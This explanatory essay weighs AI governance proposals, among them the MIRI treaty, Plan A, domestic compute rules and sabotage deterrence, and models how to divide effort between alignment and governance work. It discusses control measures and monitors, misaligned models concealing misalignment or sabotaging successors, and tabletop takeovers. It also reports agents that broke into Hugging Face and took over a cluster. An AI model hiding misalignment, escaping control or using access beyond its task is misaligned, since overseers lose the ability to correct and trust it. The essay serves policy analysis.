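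Inspection on this scale exists for nuclear material but not for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 facilities and has over 1,400 cameras. An AI inspectorate would need staff who understood frontier training, and many of them would have to come from the companies they inspected. They would also learn details about chips and models that their own governments would want to know.

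Intelligence agencies would keep monitoring other countries whether or not the treaty allowed it. The draft encourages this monitoring and, like several nuclear treaties, forbids countries to hide from each other's satellites. It also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. An American agency that reported a secret Chinese cluster to the body would therefore reveal to China what it knew, and perhaps how it had found out.

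Whistleblowers face a worse version of that problem. The draft promises them anonymity, asylum and protection for their families, but a Chinese engineer who reported a hidden cluster would have to trust that the promise of anonymity overrode the duty to share information with Beijing. The draft should state which takes precedence. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for a long time despite its large staff, so a large project will not necessarily leak.

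To verify the research ban, governments would interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Two countries could plausibly keep track of that many. But tens of millions of people may know the basics, and a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. AI agents weaken the method further, because a company with fewer scientists to interview could do more research than before.

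### Political will and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says this is true of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a near miss or a surge of public support could create that will. This possibility is a good reason to have a draft treaty ready, but it doesn't show that any country is likely to sign one.

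MIRI also proposes a staged approach. The two countries would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and start counting their chips. They would then set up secure channels and warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would test verification together and negotiate limits. The incident channel announced in September 2026 covers a small part of the second stage, but neither government has agreed to announce its training runs.

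Another objection is that the treaty would create powers that an authoritarian government would want: central control of computing, surveillance of researchers and a ban on publishing certain ideas. The reply is that racing would concentrate power even more. Scher and colleagues think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

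This reply is persuasive if such a system is likely and would obey its owners. But the treaty's powers would exist from the start and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues mention safeguards such as narrow legal authority and transparency, but their treaty articles leave most of the detail to each government. In China, no independent court would enforce those safeguards. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would raise constitutional questions that courts never settled for nuclear secrets.

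The United States would also lose its lead under the draft, as Scher and colleagues concede. They think this is worth accepting even if the chance of human extinction is only 10 per cent. A reader who thinks the chance is far smaller, or that alignment research is going well, could reasonably reject the treaty even if every verification method worked.

### Plan A: a slower race to the same place

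MIRI would freeze AI capabilities until the alignment problem is solved. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, doubts that any treaty would last that long. On 9 July 2026 it released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which superintelligence is delayed until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In its announcement, the group calls *AI 2040* a recommendation rather than a prediction, and says that superintelligence in the scenario would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

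Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how, under the deal, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that both could audit. Companies would keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that the two governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, the companies would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts. Those systems would then work on alignment inside data centres built so that they could not escape even if they tried.

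The plan's supporters argue against waiting longer because arms agreements tend to collapse (the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026). They add that better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small to find, and that either country might have hidden some of its chips at the start.

The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Whether that is enough depends on the treaty's rules. Suppose, for illustration, that a country owned the equivalent of a million H100s and hid 1.5 per cent of them. A training run on those 15,000 chips would exceed MIRI's cap in about two days. Under Plan A the hidden chips would matter less, because legal data centres would be training much stronger models. The group calculates that a secret project using the untraced 1.5 per cent would need more than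 a decade to reach runaway self-improvement. That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody can forecast well ten years ahead.

Verification for such a deal might be fairly cheap. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report an initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars. That is small next to what the leading companies spend on data centres, so cost is unlikely to stop the two governments.

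There is more disagreement about Plan A's proposal to make AI research transparent to the public. In the comments on the announcement, one critic objected that someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that chip controls no longer mattered, and wanted legal limits on sharing such work. A co-author of the plan answered that restricting speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter pointed out that if two governments shared the algorithm in secret, either could run it without telling the other.

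The plan is also vague about who decides what happens once transparency has revealed a risky practice. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes it for leaving the outcome to the views of a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". An agreed limit would at least let each side know in advance what will count as a breach, even if power decides disputes between great powers under any treaty, as a defender of the plan could reply. MIRI's consensus rule has the opposite fault, because it protects each founder so well that neither could ever lose a dispute.

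A shared ceiling would let China catch up, which gives Beijing a reason to accept the plan and Washington a reason to refuse it. The argument for accepting it anyway is that a tie is better than a race that neither side survives. The plan would also give AI systems final control over nuclear weapons around 2040, once people were very confident that those systems were aligned. This is meant to prevent any leader from seizing power or starting a war, but it would concentrate power in the AI systems instead, and a mistake about their alignment would be almost impossible to correct.

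### Starting at home

Plan A begins with an international deal, but the team behind it has since argued that domestic rules might have to come first. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively offers four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, enforced by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

A more lasting version would reserve 70 per cent of compute for customers, 25 per cent for safety research and 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with a few exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, which is often unclear. A company that used this share to improve its models would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals.

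Alternatively, the government could let companies use an AI model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would directly slow recursive self-improvement, because each generation of models would have to wait before it could help build the next. It would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage its successor's training. Auditors would have to look at what AI agents were doing inside the company and identify which of it was AI research.

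The group's preferred option is a government cap on each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors with the same access as employees. Its illustrative cap is about 1 per cent per company per month. Three companies at that level would together reach a 40 per cent risk in about 17 months. The group considers this an improvement only because full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk in the same example. These numbers are guesses, and a regulator would struggle to defend a legal limit based on them.

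The obvious objection to any domestic rule is that it would not bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less to steal. Anthropic's report of mass copying by Chinese companies partly supports this, but Chinese developers also do their own research and need to copy less as they approach the frontier. The US government could loosen the rule if China sped up, but that would give American companies a strong reason to claim that China had done so.

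Domestic rules would be much easier to check than a treaty, because American law can compel companies to open their offices and can protect staff who report violations. They also carry a different risk of abuse, since officials could use a limit based on experts' estimates of risk to punish a company they disliked. A minimum share of compute is a cruder rule, but everyone can see whether it applies equally to all companies, which is a practical reason to prefer it after the government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026.

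### Preparing without committing

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that generally favours faster innovation, would prepare now for a possible slowdown in AI development but decide later whether to begin one. It proposes that the government identify which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would offer it incentives to move computing power and staff to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

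IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures. Several would help develop the verification tools any treaty would need, through a consortium of government and industry, test sites, prizes for new methods, and one data centre designed so that outsiders could fully verify its work. The federal testing centre, CAISI, would get at least $84 million a year, which is less than the 2025 price of 3,000 H100 chips. Intelligence agencies would learn to monitor foreign compute without the other country's help, and American officials would use the dialogue with China to work on common guidelines.

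The main weakness of waiting for a threshold is that the government could respond too late. IFP cites evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, if officials needed 18 months to respond after a company crossed a threshold, the length would grow almost sixfold before they acted. IFP proposes doing the slow work now and choosing measures that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. That works well for expert staff and testing equipment. But if incentives failed, the government would need legal power to order a slowdown, which Congress would still have to grant.

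IFP also wants stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to give the United States more time and leverage. In the race models described earlier, a longer lead helps only if it does not raise hostility by as much, and these controls may make the dialogue with China less productive. IFP worries about power concentrating in companies as well as governments. A developer could gain a large advantage over everyone else by keeping its best models for internal use, but IFP also warns against creating a regulator that officials could easily misuse. Its modest measures carry little risk of such misuse, mainly because they restrict so little.

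### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely on deterrence instead of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate other states. The sabotage might begin with spies tampering with training, escalate to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and end with the bombing of the data centre. If both sides know this, neither has much reason to try to build such an AI. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe it already describes the situation of the leading powers.

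In the first game described earlier, a country's payoff is 12 if it races alone and 10 if both countries hold back. Suppose successful sabotage cuts the payoff from racing alone to 4. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, the average payoff from racing alone is 12 − 8*s*, which is less than 10 once *s* is above one quarter. A fairly unreliable threat of sabotage could therefore keep two restrained countries from racing. It would not necessarily stop two countries that were already racing, because each would still lose by being the first to hold back.

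Critics object that governments cannot tell when to act, because an AI project moves towards dominance gradually, on chips that also serve ordinary customers, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. A government might wait until it can no longer stop its rival, or act too early and attack the rival's economy for no reason. Supporters can answer that large projects employ many people and are hard to hide from spies, and that the two sides could agree in advance which acts would provoke which response. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

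The historical record gives limited support for relying on such attacks. Scher and colleagues, whose treaty also uses them as a last resort, cite the Stuxnet computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran in 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, so each might doubt that the other would carry out a threat to attack.

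Deterrence of this kind makes it harder for one country to dominate the rest, and it needs no new international authority. But it does nothing to stop a company or a president from gaining too much power at home, and it leaves decisions about war to a few officials working from secret intelligence. Combining it with a treaty would reduce the danger of mistakes. If both governments agreed to treat an undeclared cluster above a certain size as a breach, an agency that found one could demand an inspection before anyone considered an attack.

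## How to divide effort between technical alignment research and governance work

The laws and agreements that would do the most to slow AI development require political will that Washington and Beijing have not yet shown. Anyone devoting a career or a grant budget to reducing the risk from AI has to decide how much of it should go towards building that will, and how much towards making AI systems safe enough that the lack of political will does less harm. People who agree that the risk is serious disagree about how to divide the effort.

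### Three positions

One position is that binding rules are too unlikely to plan around, so effort should go into alignment research that helps even if the race continues. Anthropic reasoned much like this when it dropped its promise to pause, although it also asks for legislation and a coordinated way to slow down. A reasonable argument for this position is that if two governments will not sign a treaty whatever anyone does, drafting one wastes a year that could be spent on a monitoring method that a hurried company would install.

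MIRI holds nearly the opposite view. It did technical research for most of its history, but in 2024 it concluded that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time and prioritised policy and public communication. Its president, Nate Soares, doubts that even a slower race would be enough. In a comment collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says he expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to "converge on wrong answers" and then push ahead anyway. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is more hopeful about what researchers could do with enough time, but he doesn't expect them to get it. "We are not going to solve these problems in time," he says in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

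Others think each kind of work depends on the other. Pachocki sees two main options and recommends both: strengthening alignment and monitoring as AI advances, and coordinating to slow its development. A slowdown achieves little unless researchers use the time well, and even a good alignment method won't help much if companies under pressure refuse to adopt it.

Kokotajlo's group has seen the first of these failures in its tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. It has run about 100, of which roughly ten began with the United States and China already wanting a deal like Plan A. Those ten went much better on average, but in one of them the players restricted compute without making AI research transparent. Few people could work with the advanced models, so alignment research made little progress in several years. Then a new administration lifted the limits,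 companies rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI took over. The players made up these outcomes, so their frequency isn't evidence of the real odds, but the sequence is believable and a serious problem for anyone relying on rules alone.

### Technical work under different policies

The odds of binding rules also affect which technical research is worth doing. *AI 2040* describes five plans that an American president might choose. Its six authors include Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Kokotajlo explained the plans in August 2026 on a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare. They are ordered by how much they would slow AI, and the plans that would slow it more generally need more political will. The last column below follows from how much time each plan would provide.

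| Plan | Policy | Extra time | Most useful technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Race at full speed | None | Methods cheap enough to adopt under pressure |
| C | Use part of the American lead for safety | A few months | Control methods and automated alignment research that can start at once |
| B | Also slow China through export controls or sabotage | Somewhat more | As in Plan C, with stronger protection against theft and sabotage |
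| A | Make a verified deal with China | About ten years | Expensive but more reliable methods, and long study of AI at human level |
| S | Shut frontier development down | As long as the deal lasts | Theory, research on existing models, and verification |

Plan C is so short because the American lead is only about six months, and the United States would want to keep some of it.

Researchers can ask much more of developers under Plan A than under Plan D. Kokotajlo uses the term "safety tax" for the extra money, time or compute that a safe system needs. If an alignment method worked well but made a model ten times as expensive to train and run, a company that adopted it under Plan D would fall behind at once. Under Plan A, data centres would keep growing, so developers could make up the difference in a year or two. Kokotajlo's example is the readable chain of thought that monitors rely on.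 AI that reasons in a form people cannot read may be more efficient. If so, a race would push companies towards it, while a deal would let them go back to the readable kind.

The same is true of control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. As Astral Codex Ten describes Plan A, human-level AI systems would work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. Systems from other companies and countries would watch everything they did, and people would investigate anything suspicious. These systems would be a company's best researchers, and a company in a race is unlikely to accept such restrictions on them. The alignment roadmap published with *AI 2040* assumes the much shorter lead time of Plan C.

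A technical researcher who thinks a deal is unlikely should therefore prefer methods that are quick and need few resources, while one who expects a deal can work on methods that need more time and resources. Greenblatt thinks Plan A probably won't happen but is still worth pushing for, partly because even an incomplete or badly executed version would help.

### A simple model

Let *q* be the chance that binding rules hold, *a*₁ the chance that alignment succeeds if they do, and *a*₀ the chance that it succeeds if they don't. The overall chance of success is

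*q* × *a*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *a*₀

Suppose *a*₁ is 0.8 and *a*₀ is 0.5, and that a budget would pay for technical research that adds 0.005 to both. The research would raise the overall chance of success by 0.005, whatever *q* is. If the same budget went to governance work, every 0.01 it added to *q* would raise the overall chance by 0.003, because the chance of success is 0.3 higher with rules than without them. Governance work would have to add about 0.017 to *q* to match the research. The table gives the break-even point for other beliefs about alignment.

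| *a*₁ (with rules) | *a*₀ (without rules) | Difference | Increase in *q* worth as much as 0.005 on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.017 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

This calculation depends on how much effort can change *q*, not on its current level, so a low *q* does not by itself rule out governance work. Someone who estimates *q* at 0.05 should still choose governance work if the budget could raise it to 0.08. Technical research is the better choice for someone who estimates *q* at 0.6 but expects the budget to leave it unchanged.

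A low *q* can still be a sign that effort will not raise it much. Suppose a campaign multiplies the odds of binding rules, *q*/(1 − *q*), by 1.2. If *q* starts at 0.5, it rises by about 0.045, which beats the technical research in the first two rows of the table. If it starts at 0.05, it rises by only 0.009, which is about half of what the first row requires and slightly less than what the second does. So low odds give sceptics of binding rules some support, but they also need to show that the odds are hard to change.

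Being very pessimistic about alignment is not necessarily a reason to favour governance work either. In the third row, alignment will probably fail with or without rules, so rules would help little. This is close to Soares's view of Plan A, so he prefers a full shutdown, which he thinks has a chance if Plan A first produces evidence that alarms world leaders. In the fourth row, alignment will almost certainly succeed with or without rules. People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, such as the journalist Timothy Lee, who finds *AI 2040* implausible, would give similar numbers, and for them neither kind of work is urgent.

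The value of *q* does matter for choosing between technical projects. If *q* is 0.1, a point added to *a*₀ is worth nine times as much as a point added to *a*₁. An expensive method that companies would use only under a deal would then have to be nine times as effective as a cheap one to be worth the same effort.

### What the model omits

The model treats *q* and the two chances of alignment as separate, although each can affect the others. Technical findings can change what governments are willing to do. The Center for American Progress quotes Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks the United States could influence China a great deal just by honestly showing what it observes in its own models. A law requiring companies to report failures would also give researchers more to study, which could raise *a*₀ even if no treaty followed.

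The model also omits rules that governments adopt and then abandon. If data centres kept growing during a deal, companies that started racing again might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Suppose alignment succeeds with probability 0.8 if the deal lasts, 0.5 if there never is one, and 0.3 if it collapses. Signing is worthwhile only if the deal has more than a 40 per cent chance of lasting. Kokotajlo thinks a collapse would be no worse than having no deal, because under Plan A each side could destroy the data centres built since the deal began, and researchers would have learned something in the meantime. His argument depends on the destruction working as planned during what would probably be a severe crisis.

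In the tabletop exercises, leaders often let development continue until something frightening happened, such as an AI escaping from a data centre. They then cooperated to shut everything down, usually too late. A rule that takes effect after companies have lost control adds nothing to *a*₁, so *q* should include only rules that take effect before then.

Finally, alignment is only part of what people want from advanced AI. In one exercise the AI systems were aligned, but the American president used them to become a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world. Kokotajlo ranks concentration of power just behind loss of control among his worries. Technical alignment research does little to prevent this and could make it worse, because a dictator would want obedient systems. Governance work can help if it spreads power instead of concentrating it in a regulator. The model therefore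 undervalues good governance work and leaves out the damage that bad governance work could do.

### Can alignment succeed in a race?

The available evidence doesn't support a very high *a*₀. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

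This is reassuring about the models of July, but the main reason for the low risk weakens with every release, which is worrying for later models. The review was also fairly light, since it relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, without the wider access that the company has since promised to evaluators. Anthropic itself had become less confident by then and had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the public version.

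Part of the difficulty is how alignment training generalises to situations a model has not met before. Pachocki considers this the fundamental challenge of alignment. He cites the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which kept to the boundary against manipulating people but otherwise acted outside their task and against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them. A developer can train against every failure it has seen and still not know what a more capable model will do in a new setting. Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, but warns that alignment may not improve faster than general intelligence.

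AI systems may be able to do much of the remaining research. IFP describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on the same open problem in AI safety for about the same time, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 per cent and the researchers by 23 per cent. If results like this extended to the whole field, alignment research would speed up along with everything else, and *a*₀ could be fairly high even in a race.

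The experiment's results may not extend that far, because it used a problem with a measurable score. Kokotajlo expects alignment to take years mainly because some failures are hidden. A capable system that knew it was misaligned might conceal this until it no longer needed to, so researchers would have no score to improve. Pachocki observes that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others. Automated research is therefore likely to help least with hidden failures, which are the most serious kind.

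Kokotajlo thinks a decade might not be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy human-level AI systems, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. If he is right, rules that provided those years would make a large difference, because there might be little time without them. His median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In a simple METR forecast cited by IFP, AI does more than 99 per cent of the work by 2032. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from this automation was still low in mid-July, but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

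On this evidence, the first two rows of the table seem more realistic than the last. In those rows, raising *q* by one point is worth between a third and a half as much as raising both chances of alignment by one point each.

### How likely is an agreement?

Forecasts of *q* are harder to find than opinions about it. *AI 2040* puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even under the plan, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. His figures suggest an *a*₁ of about 0.85 and an *a*₀ below 0.5. If *a*₀ is 0.4, increasing *q* from 5 to 20 per cent would raise the overall chance of success from about 42 to 49 per cent. The forecasters have spent a great deal of time on the plan and are recommending it, so they might overrate both its chances and its benefits.

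Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, gave no probability but thought cooperation with China was more politically plausible than many people assumed. They argued that Donald Trump liked to make deals based on shared interests, and that an administration less concerned with defending a liberal world order would have one less source of conflict with Beijing. They also noted that he had spoken of AI as "the rabbit that gets away". The two governments now hold talks on AI, which partly supports their view, but neither has agreed to slow AI development.

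Kokotajlo has found that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years. The past year supports this, since the administration that came in promising to loosen restrictions on AI developers took two of Anthropic's models off the market. But a discovery about Mythos's hacking abilities probably did more than any campaign to change the administration's mind. This makes it hard to estimate how much governance work can change *q*. The main effect of such work may be to have laws, tests and trained officials ready when an event creates demand for them.

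A domestic law is more likely than a treaty but would probably achieve less. Suppose a law would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points and a treaty by 45, as in the calculation from Kokotajlo's figures. Work that made the law 5 points more likely would then be worth about as much as work that made the treaty 1 point more likely. The law could also help bring about the treaty, since Kokotajlo thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously once the United States had made real sacrifices at home.

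### People and money

An extra person or dollar tends to achieve more in a field with few people and little money, because the most promising projects usually get funded first. The public bodies that would check compliance with binding rules are small. The European AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety, and even the budget that IFP proposes for CAISI would be small compared with what a leading developer spends. A few dozen capable people could noticeably change what such an agency can do. By contrast, MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, though only some of those staff work on safety.

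The two fields are hard to compare by headcount because much of the work belongs to both or neither. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions is doing both alignment research and product development. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities may be helping a developer, a regulator and a treaty negotiator.

Alignment research needs compute as much as it needs people, and developers own nearly all of the compute. A law that moved even 5 per cent of a leading developer's compute to alignment research would probably provide more than any charity could buy. Governance work may therefore be the most effective way to get compute for technical research.

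Another reason to spread effort is that any single plan can fail in many ways. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's safety plan of April 2025 to work. If each condition were independent and 90 per cent likely, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 per cent. A treaty also requires governments to agree, find nearly all the chips, and keep the deal through several changes of leadership. A donor who funded only one of these plans would be relying on all of its conditions being met.

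An individual's aptitude will often matter more than the averages. Even if a point on *q* is worth only a third of a point on alignment, someone ten times as good at drafting legislation as at training models should draft legislation.

### Work that helps with both

Some work raises the chance of binding rules and the chance of alignment together, so its value depends less on the uncertain inputs above.

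Evaluations are the clearest case of work that helps both alignment research and governance. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how far an AI agent knowingly exceeded what its user intended and by how deceptive it was. Alignment researchers can use such records to see which failures are becoming more common, and legislators can use them to decide what companies should be legally required to report. But evaluators depend on the companies' consent. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither. A legal right of access would make evaluations more useful to both fields. Evaluations also have to be updated constantly, since Anthropic's best tests of automated research have become too easy for its models.

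Verification research is mostly engineering work that serves governance, but it could also improve safety without a treaty. According to IFP, OpenAI's models took over one of the company's own computing clusters during the July incident. Equipment that shows an inspector what a group of chips is running could also help the company that owns them notice an agent using them without permission. People who can design secure hardware are well placed to do this work, and private donors already pay for some of it. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to Plan A, has recommended grants for organisations that build such equipment.

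Alignment methods that lower the safety tax (what a company gives up by being careful) can make companies more likely to be careful during a race, once the methods' developers publish them. Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier to sustain.

The main objection is that alignment research can speed up the race. Pachocki acknowledges that progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is an alignment method in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to produce more of the kind they prefer. It was also key to training the first AI assistants. By making language models useful to ordinary people, it helped create the market that companies now compete for.

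In the model above, suppose a new method adds 0.02 to the chance of success with or without rules, but also makes AI so much more profitable that the chance of binding rules falls by 0.04. If rules add 0.3 to the chance of success, the method still yields a net gain of 0.008, but if they add 0.5, the gain disappears. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think alignment is nearly hopeless without rules, which may be one reason MIRI takes it more seriously than the companies do.

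The concern that alignment research speeds up the race applies much less to some research than to other research. Companies will pay for methods that make their products more obedient and pleasant to use, so an outside funder adds little by funding such methods and may only bring the next release forward. Companies have less commercial reason to look for hidden deception or to work out how to contain a model that nobody trusts, so donors with this concern can fund that work.
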